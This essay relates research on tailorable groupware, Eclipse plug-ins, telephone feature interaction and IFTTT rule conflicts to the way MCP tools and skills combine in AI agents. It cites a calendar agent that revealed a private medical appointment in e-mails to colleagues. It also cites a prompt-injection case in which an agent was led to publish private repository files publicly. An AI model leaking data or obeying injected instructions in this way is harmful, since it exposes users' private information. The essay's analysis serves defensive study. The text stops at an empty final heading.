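# How separately added tools interact in AI agents, and what research on user-tailored software predicts

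## Software that users assemble, from groupware to AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing a tool and reading the result. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read information or to act, for example to search a mailbox or send a message. People extend their agents by adding tools and skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a particular kind of task. The developers of these tools and skills rarely know what else a user has installed and cannot test every combination, but the parts still affect one another. Engineers call it a feature interaction when one feature changes how another behaves, for better or worse.

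People were combining separately built software long before language models. Since about 1990, researchers have studied tailoring, in which users change software while it is in use. Much of their work concerned groupware, which is software that people use to work together, such as shared workspaces, calendars and mail. Tailoring is part of the wider field of end-user development, in which people who are not professional programmers create or modify software. *End-User Development* (Lieberman, Paternó and colleagues, 2006) listed spreadsheets, word-processor macros and e-mail filters as forms that were already widespread. For both shared workspaces and agents, the object of study is the composition, which consists of the parts available together, the order in which they run and the paths that data takes between them.

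### Why groupware had to change in use

A company that sells office software cannot know in advance which offices will use it. Kahler's thesis *Supporting Collaborative Tailoring* (2001) collects the reasons that earlier researchers gave for letting users change such software themselves. Trigg pointed out that people and tasks differ, that work changes over time, and that workers are often unsure how they do their own jobs. Oppermann and Reiterer wrote that sellers face a dilemma, because a program that meets every user's needs at all times becomes unmanageable, while one built for a single user with a single task is almost useless to anyone else. They proposed continuing development after people start using the software.

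Groupware also changes the work it was meant to support. Kahler's *More Than WORDs* describes a section of a German federal ministry whose members wrote texts by hand and sent them to a typing pool. After the section got desktop computers and groupware, its members began to type the shorter documents themselves, which changed the division of labour between the section and the pool. Kahler doubts that anyone can foresee such changes in a particular organisation.

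A setting that suits one person may also bother a colleague. POLITeam, a project that introduced groupware in German government offices, faced this problem when designing a tool for finding documents in a shared workspace. The people it interviewed wanted nearly unlimited search for themselves but disliked the thought of others looking through their folders. Kahler's thesis sums up the attitude as "I want to see yours but you may not see mine". In the ministry, searching other people's virtual desktops was taboo for everyone except the head of department and the person responsible for the registry. Users also differed in whether they looked for a document by its name, its owner or the date of its last change, and in whether they wanted one window of results or several. No fixed design could satisfy them all, so the project rebuilt the tool in a form that users could rearrange.

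### Three levels of tailoring

*Tailorable Groupware* (Mørch, Stiemerling and Wulf, 1998) defines tailoring as modifying an application in the context of its use, to meet needs that the original design did not account for. Mørch had earlier divided tailoring into three levels, and the search tool provides an example of each.

- **Customization** is choosing among options that the developers prepared. A user who has the results sorted by date instead of by name customizes the tool.
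- **Integration** is joining existing parts in a new way. A user who adds a second result window, so that documents from the user's own desktop appear apart from everyone else's, has changed the composition without writing any code.
- **Extension** is adding new code. One section manager wanted to see documents older than three months in a separate window. The kit had no part that sorted by age, so a programmer would have had to write one.

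Each level requires more of the user than the one before. *Tailorable Groupware* reports that most tailorable systems of the time supported only customization. *Component-Based Technologies For End-User Development* describes the middle level as a layer between customization and programming. It interested researchers because it promised considerable power to people who could not program. This level also most resembles what people now do with agents.

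### Components and ports

Integration needs components, which are separately built parts with defined connection points that other people can combine without seeing the code. Wulf, Pipek and Won (2008), in *Component-based tailorability*, take their definition from the software engineer Clemens Szyperski, who also requires a component to state everything it needs from its surroundings. They call the connection points ports. An output port emits events or data of a certain type, and an input port receives them.

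A simple version of the search tool has six components. The user types a document name into a name field and presses a start button, which triggers the search engine. The engine queries the groupware's database and passes the list of hits to a location switch, which splits the list in two. Documents on the user's own desktop go to a result list, which shows their names and dates. Documents on other people's desktops go to a counter, which shows only how many there are. This is a workable settlement of the privacy dispute from the interviews, but it depends entirely on how the components are connected. If someone connects the switch's second output to another result list, the names of colleagues' documents appear on the screen, even though every component works as before.

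To change the tool, a user switched it from use mode to tailoring mode, where the components appeared as boxes. Empty circles marked input ports, filled circles marked output ports, and lines showed the connections. Ports that could be connected had the same colour. In the component model behind the later versions, a connection is valid only if the ports match in both type and name. Wulf and colleagues later built further checks for faulty assemblies. At a workshop in Bonn, four employees of a German state's representative body tried the tailoring mode. All four built search tools of varying complexity, but project members helped them, so the result is weak evidence of how they would have fared alone. In later studies, Wulf and colleagues found that users had more difficulty with components that are invisible during use, such as the search engine and the switches, than with the buttons and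 windows.

Experienced users could combine about twenty components, store the assembly as one larger component and share it. A beginner could then make a first search tool from two such assemblies. The staff of the state's representative body preferred to leave even this to one administrative clerk, who already looked after the computers and would prepare several versions for colleagues to choose from. The system saved each tool in a file on a server. The file listed the components and every connection between them, and the software read it at each start to rebuild the tool.

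### One turn of an agent's loop

A language model without tools can only advise. It proposes a list of steps (open the calendar, find the document, send the e-mail) and the user carries them out, as Granados (2026) describes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*. To let models act on outside systems, the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024, a common standard by which programs called servers offer tools to agents. In the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification, the application the user works in is called the host, and the connectors inside it are called clients. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

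The current rules for tools are in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), and its example of a weather service is enough to follow one turn:

1. The client asks the server for its tools. The answer contains a name (`get_weather`), a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool expects. Here the only input is a location.
2. The host puts this information into the model's context, the text that the model receives before it produces its next output. The user's request is in there too, along with the descriptions of other available tools.
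3. The model picks a tool and fills in its arguments. For a question about New York it produces a call to `get_weather` with "New York" as the location.
4. The client sends the call to the server, which runs the function and returns a result: 72°F, partly cloudy.
5. The host adds the result to the context, and the model either answers the user or calls another tool.

More can go wrong between the parts of an agent when it has several tools instead of one. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that resolves calendar conflicts with one tool to list events, another to update them and a third to send e-mail. A user enters an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and e-mails the colleagues concerned, revealing the reason. Nobody had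 connected the calendar to the e-mail tool, but a calendar tool had put the appointment's title in the model's context, and the model used it when filling in the e-mail tool's arguments.

In this arrangement, the model connects the tools by passing data between them. This is especially clear in the July 2026 version of MCP, which removed the sessions that let a server keep information between calls. A server that manages a shopping basket now returns an identifier when it creates the basket, and the model has to copy that identifier into each later call that adds an item. The protocol's maintainers consider this an improvement over hidden session state because the identifier is visible to the model, which can pass it between tools.

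A tool therefore meets only part of the older definition of a component. Its input schema is much like an input port, and its developer may add an output schema, though MCP does not require one. MCP also has no rule about which output may go into which input. A groupware user could not join two ports of different types, but a model can turn almost any result into text that another tool accepts. This is why agents are so flexible, and it is also how the appointment's title got into the e-mail. A tool fails Szyperski's stricter condition too, because what it ends up doing depends partly on what else is in the context, which its developer cannot list in advance.

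### How servers and skills are added

A user or an administrator adds an MCP server in the host's settings and, where necessary, grants it access to an account. The client then fetches the server's list of tools. If the server later changes the list, it can notify the client, which fetches it again, so the set of tools can change without any action by the user. Two servers may also each offer a tool called `search`, because the protocol specifies unique tool names only within one server. The client then has to distinguish them.

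A skill is usually a folder of files that the user copies or installs where the agent looks for skills. Its main file opens with a name and a short description, which go into the context at the start. The agent reads the full instructions when a task seems to match. Those instructions may specify which tools to use and in what order. In Mørch's levels, installing somebody else's skill or server looks like integration, and programming a new server is plainly extension. Writing a skill in everyday language does not quite fit the levels, because it gives the agent new behaviour without programming.

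Each added part may bring a capability, a kind of access such as reading files or sending data to the network. An unsafe composition is a set of parts that can together cause a harm that none of them can cause alone. The calendar agent is an example, because the tool that lists events cannot send anything to colleagues and the mail tool has no access to the appointment. That agent made a mistake, but an attacker can cause the same kind of leak on purpose.

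In a prompt injection, an agent reads material containing text that the model treats as an instruction. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on the code-hosting site GitHub in which injected instructions caused an agent to read files in a private repository and publish their contents in a public one.

### The two cases side by side

| | Groupware search tool | AI agent with MCP servers and skills |
|---|---|---|
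| Who builds the parts? | Professional developers write the basic components; experienced users share assemblies of them | Developers of servers and skills, mostly independent of one another; some users write their own |
| Who selects them? | The user, or a local expert on behalf of colleagues | The user or an administrator chooses what to install; the model chooses among the installed parts at each step |
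| Who connects them? | The person who tailors the tool, by joining ports | The model, by using one tool's result in another tool's arguments; a skill may suggest the order |
| When? | In tailoring mode, before the search runs | During the task, again at every turn |
| What record of the connections remains? | A file that lists every component and connection | No plan of the connections; at most a log of the calls, if the host keeps one |

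Applying research on user-tailored software to AI agents is an inference. The tailoring researchers wrote about work software and rarely about security, and they assumed a user who connects the parts, runs the tool and looks at the result. Their findings about separately built parts, or about how people choose them, have a fair chance of applying to agents. Findings that depend on the user seeing how the parts are connected are much less certain to apply, because in an agent the model makes the connections and the user may see very little of this.

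In January 2026, Doshi and colleagues described the failures of tool-using agents as feature interactions. They argue that complex systems often fail when features that are safe on their own conflict, and that the risk in agents comes less from individual tool calls than from how tools, data flows and contexts combine. Their argument comes from safety engineering and doesn't rely on the groupware studies. The paper is a short proposal based on the calendar example and a formal model of it, so it gives good reason to look for interactions between tools but doesn't measure how common they are.

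## Adding a part: who does it and what they check

If the danger lies in combinations, the earliest anyone could catch a bad one is when somebody adds a part. Researchers studying user-tailored software watched office workers, programmers and engineers do this. They found a lot of copying and asking around, but little methodical checking.

### Time, trouble and the decision to customize

Mackay (1991), in *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software*, studied 51 people who ran Project Athena, a network of about 1,100 Unix workstations at MIT. They ranged from secretaries to systems programmers, and each could choose a text editor, a window manager and much else, then adjust these through settings files. Over four months, Mackay interviewed them in their offices, went through the files with them and automatically recorded when the files changed. During that time, more than half the staff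 moved offices and the network got a major software upgrade, so people had many changes to react to.

Most of the staff changed their settings only when something prompted them to. The two most common triggers, at 43% each, were an upgrade whose effects people wanted to undo and noticing that they kept repeating the same task. Seeing something neat that they wanted for themselves prompted 39%. Lack of time was by far the most common barrier, at 63%, and a third of the staff found the changes too hard to make. People who cited lack of time often meant that they didn't know how long a change would take and would not risk it. One user left customizing for quiet periods because a mistake would hold up real work. Mackay concludes that users "satisfice", or settle for a setup that is good enough. They were also most likely to customize a program when it was new to them and they knew least about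 it.

In *User Customization of a Word Processor* (1996), Page, Johnsgard and colleagues disputed this picture. They recruited 101 registered WordPerfect users for what they described as a study of general word-processor use. After 28 days they collected the users' configuration files and compared them with the factory settings. Ninety-two percent had changed something, with an average of 9.1 changes each. Heavy users had changed more, while job title, education and computer experience made no significant difference. Page and colleagues take this to mean that people who depend on a program do adapt it, however busy they are.

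The two results are closer than the dispute suggests. Page and colleagues counted any departure from the defaults, including a new interval between automatic backups, which 37% of participants had set. At Athena, too, 78% had customized something, but only 11% had gone through their whole environment systematically, and all of those were current or former programmers. Most people customize, but few do it methodically. Ease also matters a great deal. In WordPerfect, 77% changed the Button Bar, a row of buttons that was easy to rearrange, but only 4% changed the pull-down menus. Neither study recorded whether people checked a change against the rest of their setup, but the 11% figure and what Mackay's interviewees said about time suggest that they seldom did.

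### Borrowed setups

People took settings from each other instead of working them out for themselves. All 51 of the Athena staff had borrowed at least some of their files. For *Patterns of Sharing Customizable Software* (1990), Mackay traced who had given files to whom and found that over three-quarters of the staff had received some from colleagues on joining. Staff also rated how often they used different sources of information, from 0 (never) to 3 (often). Asking a person scored 2.4, copying a file to experiment with scored 2.3, and writing one's own scored 1.1. Systems programmers, however, preferred the manual pages and the source code.

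Borrowing a file that already works for somebody makes sense because it is less likely to break, but the file has only been shown to work in that person's environment and for that person's job. Mackay's other site was a corporate research laboratory where 18 people used a program that sorted e-mail by if-then rules. One highly technical user had written almost 100 rules. A colleague adopted the entire set, quickly found it unsuitable and stopped using the program for many months. Others added one or two of the same rules to their own. At Athena, some people linked to a colleague's file instead of copying it, so their own environment changed whenever the colleague edited the file.

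Kahler found similar habits in twelve interviews with users of Microsoft Word in four settings. In the marketing division of a carmaker, an experienced user built a template with macros (small programs that automate a series of steps) for presenting data in tables. He discussed it with his colleagues, got his boss's approval and put it on the network. Most of the department could edit it, but he gave read-only access to one colleague whose skills he doubted. A law student who worked at home noticed an unfamiliar toolbar on a fellow student's screen, asked for a demonstration and tried to rebuild it on his own computer.

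Kahler then wrote an extension to Word that gave a group a shared store for templates and toolbars. Authors could attach a note about what an item was for, and a preview feature showed a toolbar on the screen temporarily. A preview suits toolbars because most of what they do is visible at once, but it would reveal much less about an agent's skill, whose instructions may matter only for certain tasks.

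### The colleague who knows what works

A few people did most of the sharing. At Athena, highly skilled programmers tried new software first and left their files open for anyone to copy, without checking whether the files suited other people. Another group, whom Mackay calls translators, talked to their colleagues and made simpler files to fit those colleagues' needs. Translators made up 20% of the staff, and almost every department had one, usually self-appointed.

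Translators rarely had technical training, and their files were more likely to contain errors. They were also the people most likely to help newcomers set up, so the errors spread. The administration group's manager found that the translator's files were faulty and confusing. She told her staff to ignore them and took over the job herself, but never told the translator. Few managers at Athena knew that their staff exchanged files, and none knew how much.

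Gantt and Nardi (1992) describe a better-organized version of the same role in *Gardeners and Gurus*. They interviewed 24 people in seven companies that used computer-aided design software. Ordinary users there relied on "local developers", engineers or architects who had learned more about the software than their colleagues and wrote macros for them. Three of the companies had given the role some official standing, and one called the people who held it gardeners. Gardeners tested useful macros that users had written, and modified them if necessary, before passing them to the whole group.

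Gantt and Nardi did not find the kind of faulty code that caused problems at Athena, which they attribute to the local developers' greater expertise. But 14 of the 21 users they interviewed were local developers or gardeners, so the people best placed to complain about bad macros were a minority.

Local experts were valuable because they knew the combination of software and standard macros that their colleagues used. A gardener could test a macro in that same setup, and colleagues knew whom to ask when it failed. The administrative clerk who prepared search tools for a German state's representative body told Kahler that he wanted a private space where he could work on unfinished versions before anyone else had access to them.

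### Eclipse, a workplace made of plug-ins

Most of this sharing took place between people who knew each other. Open platforms later made it common to install add-ons from strangers. *Online Customization Sharing Ecosystems*, by Haraty, McGrenere and Bunt, reports interviews with 20 people who had long experience of sharing their work this way. The closest precedent for agents is Eclipse, a programming tool in which every function is a plug-in. Companies, open-source projects and hobbyists make the plug-ins, and users choose which to combine.

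Draxler and Stevens (2011), in *Supporting the Collaborative Appropriation of an Open Software Ecosystem*, surveyed Eclipse users and analysed the configurations of 76 installations. They found 2,428 different plug-ins, with an average of 326 per installation. Users handle these in packages called features. Installations had 42 features on average, ranging from 3 to 196.

To measure how far two installations differ, Draxler and Stevens compare their sets of features, A and B:

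d(A, B) = (|A\B| + |B\A|) / (|A| + |B|)

Here |A| is the number of features in A, and |A\B| is the number that are in A but not in B. Suppose one developer has six features (a Java editor, a Python editor, a debugger, a spelling checker, a bug tracker and a version-control client) and another has four (the same Java editor, debugger and version-control client, plus a database viewer). Three features are only in the first installation and one is only in the second, so the distance is (3 + 1) / (6 + 4) = 0.4. The distance ranges from 0 for identical installations to 1 for installations with no features in common.

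The average distance in the sample was 0.42. Two installations of 42 features each at that distance would share about 24, and each would have 18 that the other lacked. If that average is right, Draxler and Stevens exaggerate when they say that practically no installation resembles another. However, their averaging formula, as printed in a note, appears to divide by twice the number of pairs. If they calculated it that way, the true average is 0.84 and their wording is fair. The measure also depends on how many features each installation has, not just which ones. An installation of 3 features gets a distance of 0.97 from one of 196 even when the larger one includes all 3.

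Even at 0.42, central testing cannot cover this much variety. The Eclipse Foundation, which maintains the core, ends each yearly development cycle with one or two months of integration tests and bug fixing. These tests cover the parts it releases together, but users also install others. For example, 40% of the installations contained plug-ins from independent projects for Subversion, a version-control system. The 418 different features in the sample make 87,153 possible pairs and about 12 million sets of three, not counting different versions. Most of those sets will never occur, but the foundation's testers cannot know which ones will. Testing the standard package also gives little evidence of how an installation with 18 other features will behave.

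So users had to do the checking, and they again relied on colleagues. Sixty-five percent of the respondents had received plug-ins from colleagues. At a small German software company where Draxler and Stevens did a case study, the chief executive preferred to ask someone who had already used a plug-in, and would adopt or drop it on that person's word. One developer copied the whole Eclipse installation before adding anything, then worked with the new version for a while and kept the old one as a backup. This tests the actual combination, but it only catches faults that appear during the trial. One such fault appeared when a colleague updated the company's Subversion server and several developers could no longer connect. Everyone who noticed went to the person responsible, who soon found a client version that worked and told the rest.

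Draxler later studied workgroups in seven German organizations for the thesis *The appropriation of a software ecosystem* (2014). The users faced a maintenance dilemma because their tools were under continuous development and sometimes unstable.

### Registries and what they inspect

The supply of parts for agents is already far larger. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) counted 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records in August 2026 in the public MCP registry, where anyone can publish. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 20,000 tools on the independent platform mcp.so, and more than 934,000 skills on SkillsMP only months after its launch. These catalogues count different things, and a listing is no evidence that anyone uses the item.

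The tools have also become more consequential. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that Stein analysed 177,436 published tools and found that those that act on outside systems rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026.

A platform can vet tools before it distributes them. Hu and colleagues sort the available methods into those that search a tool's name and description for suspicious text and those that examine its code or run it in a sealed-off environment. Both kinds check only one tool at a time. Even then, the scanners that Hu and colleagues tried missed many malicious tools and raised many false alarms. Platforms also can't analyze the code of a tool that its developer offers only as a remote service.

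Even a perfect scanner that checks tools one at a time would correctly approve both the calendar tool and the mail tool in Doshi and colleagues' example, because neither is at fault. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), an analysis of 10,121 MCP servers, likewise concludes that securing them requires analyzing tool chains as well as individual tools.

An approval can also go out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* found that servers that had silently changed what they advertise between versions had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity security finding. Users of these servers are in much the same position as the Athena staff who linked to a colleague's file, except that they don't know the person who maintains what they depend on.

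### Choosing without a local expert

There is little evidence on how people choose from this supply. For *Beyond the Protocol* (2025), researchers built a mock marketplace with 13 MCP servers and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Each server came with a description, source code and set-up instructions. The researchers did not mention that some of the servers were malicious. The participants included students, developers and security practitioners, and at least two of them, both ordinary users, identified none of the malicious servers. Participants had to choose a set of servers, but the score counted only how many were malicious, so it did not measure whether good servers worked badly together.

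*Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined configuration files in 2,853 public GitHub repositories and found that developers widely add plain instruction files for their agents, but rarely add MCP servers or skills with scripts. *Skill Roulette* (2026) cites a survey that found 2,430 skills in 547 repositories, an average of about 4.4 per repository. In another sample it cites, 26.4% of public skills lacked the description that tells an agent when to use them. These findings cover programmers' shared projects and leave out whatever people install privately.

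Sharing works much as it did at Athena. Anyone can pass on a skill by copying its folder, and a configuration file in a shared repository applies one person's choices to everyone who works there. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, according to *@skills* (2026), a plug-in can bundle skills with MCP servers, so a single installation may add several parts. Whoever assembles the bundle has a role similar to the translator's and can at least try the parts together. But the author of a public bundle won't be nearby to help when it conflicts with something the recipient already had.

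Removal is even less well documented. In the older studies, 44% of the WordPerfect users had taken buttons off the Button Bar, and 16% of the Athena staff said they deleted customizations they no longer needed. The lack of comparable figures for agents is more serious because an unused MCP server may still have access to an account, while an unused button only takes up space.

Nothing in this evidence fully replaces the local expert. Registry scans check items one at a time, and bundle authors know only their own bundles. An administrator who approves servers for a company comes closest, if they test the servers together and hear about failures. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) advises anyone adopting a server for a particular product to verify which operations it exposes, and tells those in regulated or sensitive fields to do their own review. This advice is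 sound, but it leaves the checking to individual users, who lacked the time in Mackay's study.

### What the tailoring studies predict

If agent users behave like the people in these studies, they will add servers and skills to meet an immediate need, or copy a setup that works for someone else, and few will check a new part against the ones they already have. Since setups vary, many combinations won't get a real test until people use them. This inference may not hold, because the people in the older studies mostly risked lost time, and the risk of leaked data might make agent users more careful.

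The problem could be worse with agents for two reasons. First, copying a folder is about as easy as adding a button to the Button Bar, so the barriers that held people back at Athena are largely gone, but checking a combination still takes just as long. Second, a trial period reveals less. The calendar agent would have passed every trial until somebody entered an appointment with a private title. Some applications ask the user to confirm individual tool calls, but only after the user has chosen the set of tools. On the other hand, a team that keeps its agent's configuration in a shared repository may have more uniform setups than Eclipse users did, and one member could test them for everyone. The low use of MCP servers and scripted skills in the GitHub sample also suggests that many projects had little to combine at the beginning of 2026.

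Agent research supports the part of the prediction about supply, since the registries are large and open and the usual checks cover single items. It has barely tested the part about behaviour. *MCP-Eco* (2026) collected 9,200 declarations of the servers that software projects use, but leaves the question of which servers people declare together to future research. Researchers could use those records to calculate Draxler and Stevens's distance for agents. Finding out what people checked before they installed a server would take interviews like Mackay's, with the configuration files open.

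## How separately built features interfere with each other

When nobody tests a combination of features in advance, people first try it out during their work. Telephone engineers have long dealt with this problem. Once computers began to control telephone switches in the 1960s, companies could offer extra features such as call forwarding and voice mail, and each customer could subscribe to a different selection. Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, writes such a system as B + F1 + F2 + ..., where B is the basic service, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for whatever method combines them. Telephone features interact especially often because they all modify the same service, a live conversation between people.

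### Two features on one busy line

Suppose Bob subscribes to Voice Mail and Parallel Ringing. Voice Mail answers and takes a message when his phone is busy. Parallel Ringing makes both his desk phone and his mobile ring for each call to him. When someone answers one phone, the other stops ringing, but if one can't take the call, the other keeps ringing.

A colleague is using the desk phone while Bob is out with his mobile, and Alice calls:

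1. Parallel Ringing sends the call to both phones.
2. The desk phone is busy, so Voice Mail answers there.
3. Parallel Ringing registers that someone has answered and stops ringing the mobile.
4. Alice leaves a message, although Bob could have taken the call.

Both features worked as specified. Voice Mail is supposed to answer a busy phone, and Parallel Ringing is supposed to stop once somebody answers. Testing either feature alone would not reveal the fault. An engineer could rewrite Voice Mail so that it waits until every phone has failed to answer, but its developers would have to know about Parallel Ringing and every later feature that responds to a busy line.

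Zave describes a more general solution for "busy treatments", which are features that deal with a busy line by forwarding the call, interrupting the person on the phone, trying again later or offering voice mail. Each treatment has an action, a condition and a priority, and the system applies only the action of the highest-priority treatment whose condition holds. Take two treatments, B1 with condition E1 and B2 with condition E2, where B2 has the higher priority. The system then applies B1's action only when this is true:

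E1 and not E2

The priority rule has the same effect as writing "and not E2" into B1, so adding B2 doesn't require editing B1. Without the rule, adding a top-priority treatment to ten existing ones would mean editing all ten.

B1 and B2 still interact under the priority rule. B1's description still specifies its action whenever E1 holds, and B2 sometimes prevents that action, but the designers want this interaction. Zave writes that the existence of good interactions "cannot be overemphasized", since most of the literature assumes that all interactions are bad. Managing interactions therefore means finding them, separating the good from the bad, preventing the bad ones and enabling the good ones.

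It can be impossible to tell whether an interaction is good or bad by looking only at the features. In another of Zave's examples, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Alice is on vacation and her secretary, Bob, is temporarily working at Carol's phone, a call to Alice should go on to Carol's phone. If Bob is on vacation and Alice is borrowing his office, the same settings send her calls to Carol, Bob's secretary, when they should stop at Bob's phone. A program could report that the two forwardings combine, but it couldn't determine whether this is a fault without information about why people set them up.

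### E-mail and groupware

Researchers soon applied the same kind of analysis to e-mail. Hall presented a model of e-mail features at a workshop on feature interaction in 2000, and Calder and Miller developed a more detailed version in *Generalising Feature Interactions in Email*. They used a model checker, a program that examines every state a modelled system can reach, and extended the results to any number of e-mail clients.

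One of Zave's examples shows how two harmless email features can together expose someone. Bob wants to write to Alice without revealing who he is, so he uses a remailer, a service that gives him an anonymous address and forwards Alice's messages to his real one. He also has an automatic vacation reply. When he goes away and Alice writes to the anonymous address, the remailer forwards her message to Bob's real mailbox, and the vacation reply goes to her from his real address. Both features work as intended, and the leak stays hidden until Bob takes a vacation, much as the calendar agent's leak stayed hidden until someone entered a private appointment.

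Teege (2000), in *Users as Composers*, brought an approach from telephone networks into groupware research. It has users tailor software by combining features, meaning properties that the system should have. The usual approach to tailoring by composition came from software engineering and had users join parts. Teege argues that combining features often suits groupware better, recommends offering both approaches, and demonstrates them together in workflow management, where software passes a task from one person to the next.

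In the search tool for shared workspaces, a second result window is a part, with a place on the screen and lines connecting it to other components. "Never show the names of colleagues' documents" is a property, and it applies to every result window, including any added later. People probably find it easier to say which properties they want than which parts would produce them. But checks on ports are much less help with properties, because "never show colleagues' document names" and "show the title of the newest document in every window" contradict each other even if no line connects the components involved.

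In Teege's terms, MCP servers, such as one that offers a mailbox, are parts, while many skills are closer to properties. For example, a skill that makes the agent keep a copy of every document it handles affects the use of any tool that touches a document. This suggests that people who install several skills should expect the kind of interference that telephone engineers described, even when the tools are largely unrelated.

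### Five ways to interfere

Office workers and home owners also write their own features as trigger-action rules, which take the form "if this happens, do that." Such rules appeared early in groupware, as in the e-mail program whose users borrowed each other's sorting rules. In *How Do Experienced Information Lens Users Use Rules?*, Mackay, Malone and colleagues (1989) followed 13 volunteers who used such a program and found that people without significant computer experience could create rules.

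The best-known modern version is IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", a web service that connects online accounts and smart-home devices. A user might set it to turn on the lights when they get home, or to save every e-mail attachment to an online folder. IFTTT first called these rules recipes and later applets. In *Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (2019), Wang, Datta and colleagues catalogued the ways such rules can interfere with each other. Their cases and Zave's fall under five mechanisms.

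| Mechanism | Telephone features | Trigger-action rules |
|---|---|---|
| Two features compete for one event | Voice Mail and Parallel Ringing both respond to a call to a busy phone | Entering an area arms the burglar alarm; entering it also turns off the Wi-Fi on the user's phone |
| One undoes the other's effect | Call forwarding disables Voice Mail, so nobody takes a message if the forwarded call goes unanswered | Motion turns the lights on; a light coming on turns the lights off |
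| One triggers the other | Call Blocking leaves an unwelcome call unanswered, which starts Voice Mail, and the caller leaves a message | Unlocking the door sets off a rule that sends a text message |
| A loop forms | Alice's office number forwards to a mobility service, which forwards her calls to the office whenever she is there | A new appointment makes IFTTT phone the user; a missed call adds an appointment |
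| One breaks an assumption the other relies on | Bob's forwarding replaces Alice's number with his own, so Carol's block on Alice no longer works | One rule opens the window in hot weather only if the owner is home; another opens it without that condition |

The outcome of a competition may depend on which action comes first. If the phone loses its Wi-Fi before reporting its location, IFTTT never receives the event that should arm the alarm. If the report gets through first, both rules work. One successful trial therefore doesn't show that the rules will always work together.

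Rules can also trigger each other without exchanging any data. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, one rule turns on the heater at a spoken command and another opens the windows when the temperature passes 30°C. Someone outside who can make the voice assistant hear the command can heat the room until the windows open. The two rules need not share an account or a service, because only the room's temperature connects them. Finding such chains requires knowing how the devices affect their surroundings as well as what messages they send.

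The window that opens in hot weather also shows that a safeguard on one rule doesn't cover other rules that lead to the same action. A user may limit one rule to times when somebody is home, but another rule without that limit can still cause the action when the house is empty. A similar problem could arise if one skill required an agent to ask before deleting files and another included a clean-up step that deleted them without asking.

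### Half of all recipes

IFTTT gave researchers a large public collection of rules, which they had lacked for groupware. In *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite* (2017), Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues examined 19,323 unique recipes that users had shared by May 2016. They gave every trigger and action a secrecy label, which records who can know about the event, and an integrity label, which records who can cause it. The secrecy labels range from only the user, through people in the same room or a restricted online group, to everyone.

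A recipe counts as a possible violation if information flows to a wider audience, which breaks the secrecy condition, or if a less trusted source can control a more trusted action, which breaks the integrity condition. A recipe that publishes every new phone photo breaks the first, and could publish a picture of a passport. A recipe that changes the phone's wallpaper to the most popular photo in a Reddit forum breaks the second, because strangers choose the picture. As a check, two of the researchers independently labelled 80 recipes, and they agreed fully on 78% of them and partly on the rest.

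Of all the recipes, 9,637 (49.9%) had at least one possible violation. The figure falls to 37.0% if we exclude violations that depended on facts the researchers couldn't see, such as whether an online folder was shared. In the most common kind of integrity violation, which was usually harmless, a well-known news or sports site triggered an action on the user's own account or device.

The 50% figure describes recipes one at a time, although people often cite it as a measure of how rules interfere. Surbatovich and colleagues also studied combinations, but IFTTT kept private which recipes people used together, so they simulated users. News reports put IFTTT at about 20 million recipe runs a day and one million active users, which suggested about 20 recipes per user, so they tried sets of 20, 30 and 40. They drew 500 sets of each size and counted chains, in which one recipe's action can trigger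 the next.

A simulated user with 30 recipes, chosen in proportion to their popularity, had 1.2 chains on average. The chains almost always consisted of two recipes, and about half contained a recipe that definitely violated a label. In one chain, the first recipe saved any Facebook photo in which someone had tagged the user to an album on the user's phone, and the second published every new photo in that album on Flickr. Anyone who could tag the user on Facebook could therefore put a picture on the user's public Flickr page.

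The number of chains depended heavily on how the researchers built the sets. Sets of the ten most popular recipes plus ten random ones had 0.3 chains on average, and sets of the thirty most popular plus ten random ones had 2.0. Larger sets can contain more chains, but the choice of recipes also matters, so we can't tell from the simulation how many chains a typical user had.

### Two-thirds of all rule sets

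Wang and colleagues collected 315,393 IFTTT applets in October 2018, covering 674 services, and looked directly for interference. They had to work out which actions could set off which triggers. IFTTT publishes only short descriptions, from which it is hard to determine automatically that "lock the door" can't set off "humidity rises above a threshold". Assuming that every action can set off every trigger of the same service gives 6,637 links, most of them false. The researchers trained a classifier to compare the wording of the descriptions. It removed 72% of the false links but also missed 9.2% of the real ones.

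Their program, iRuler, then used model checking to search for loops, conflicts, reversals and duplicated actions. The researchers had no users' configurations either, so they assembled sets of 2 to 60 applets, with 50 trials at each size. When they chose applets according to how many people had installed them, 66% of the sets contained at least one problem. Sets with more than 15 active rules contained at least one loop on average. One loop ran through nine rules, and few people would find it by reading them.

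This figure probably overstates the trouble users had. The most common problem by far was duplication, in which two rules cause the same action. A second notification is at most a nuisance, though a second payment or dose of medicine would be serious. iRuler also treated every action that might set off a trigger as if it always did, because it had no access to settings such as the temperature a user had chosen. The researchers built their popularity-based sets by following the graph of links between applets, which would tend to select applets that can affect each other. The 66% also depends on the mix of set sizes, since larger sets have more problems and nobody knows how many people have 60 applets.

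iRuler also missed some interference. It couldn't search for bypassed conditions at all, because applets can contain extra conditions in a short piece of code that IFTTT doesn't publish. A separate test avoided artificial sets by treating all the applets each author had published as one configuration. With duplication left out, about one in five authors would have a problem after activating at least ten of their rules. But authors may publish applets for other people and never use them together themselves.

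### Can people spot the problem?

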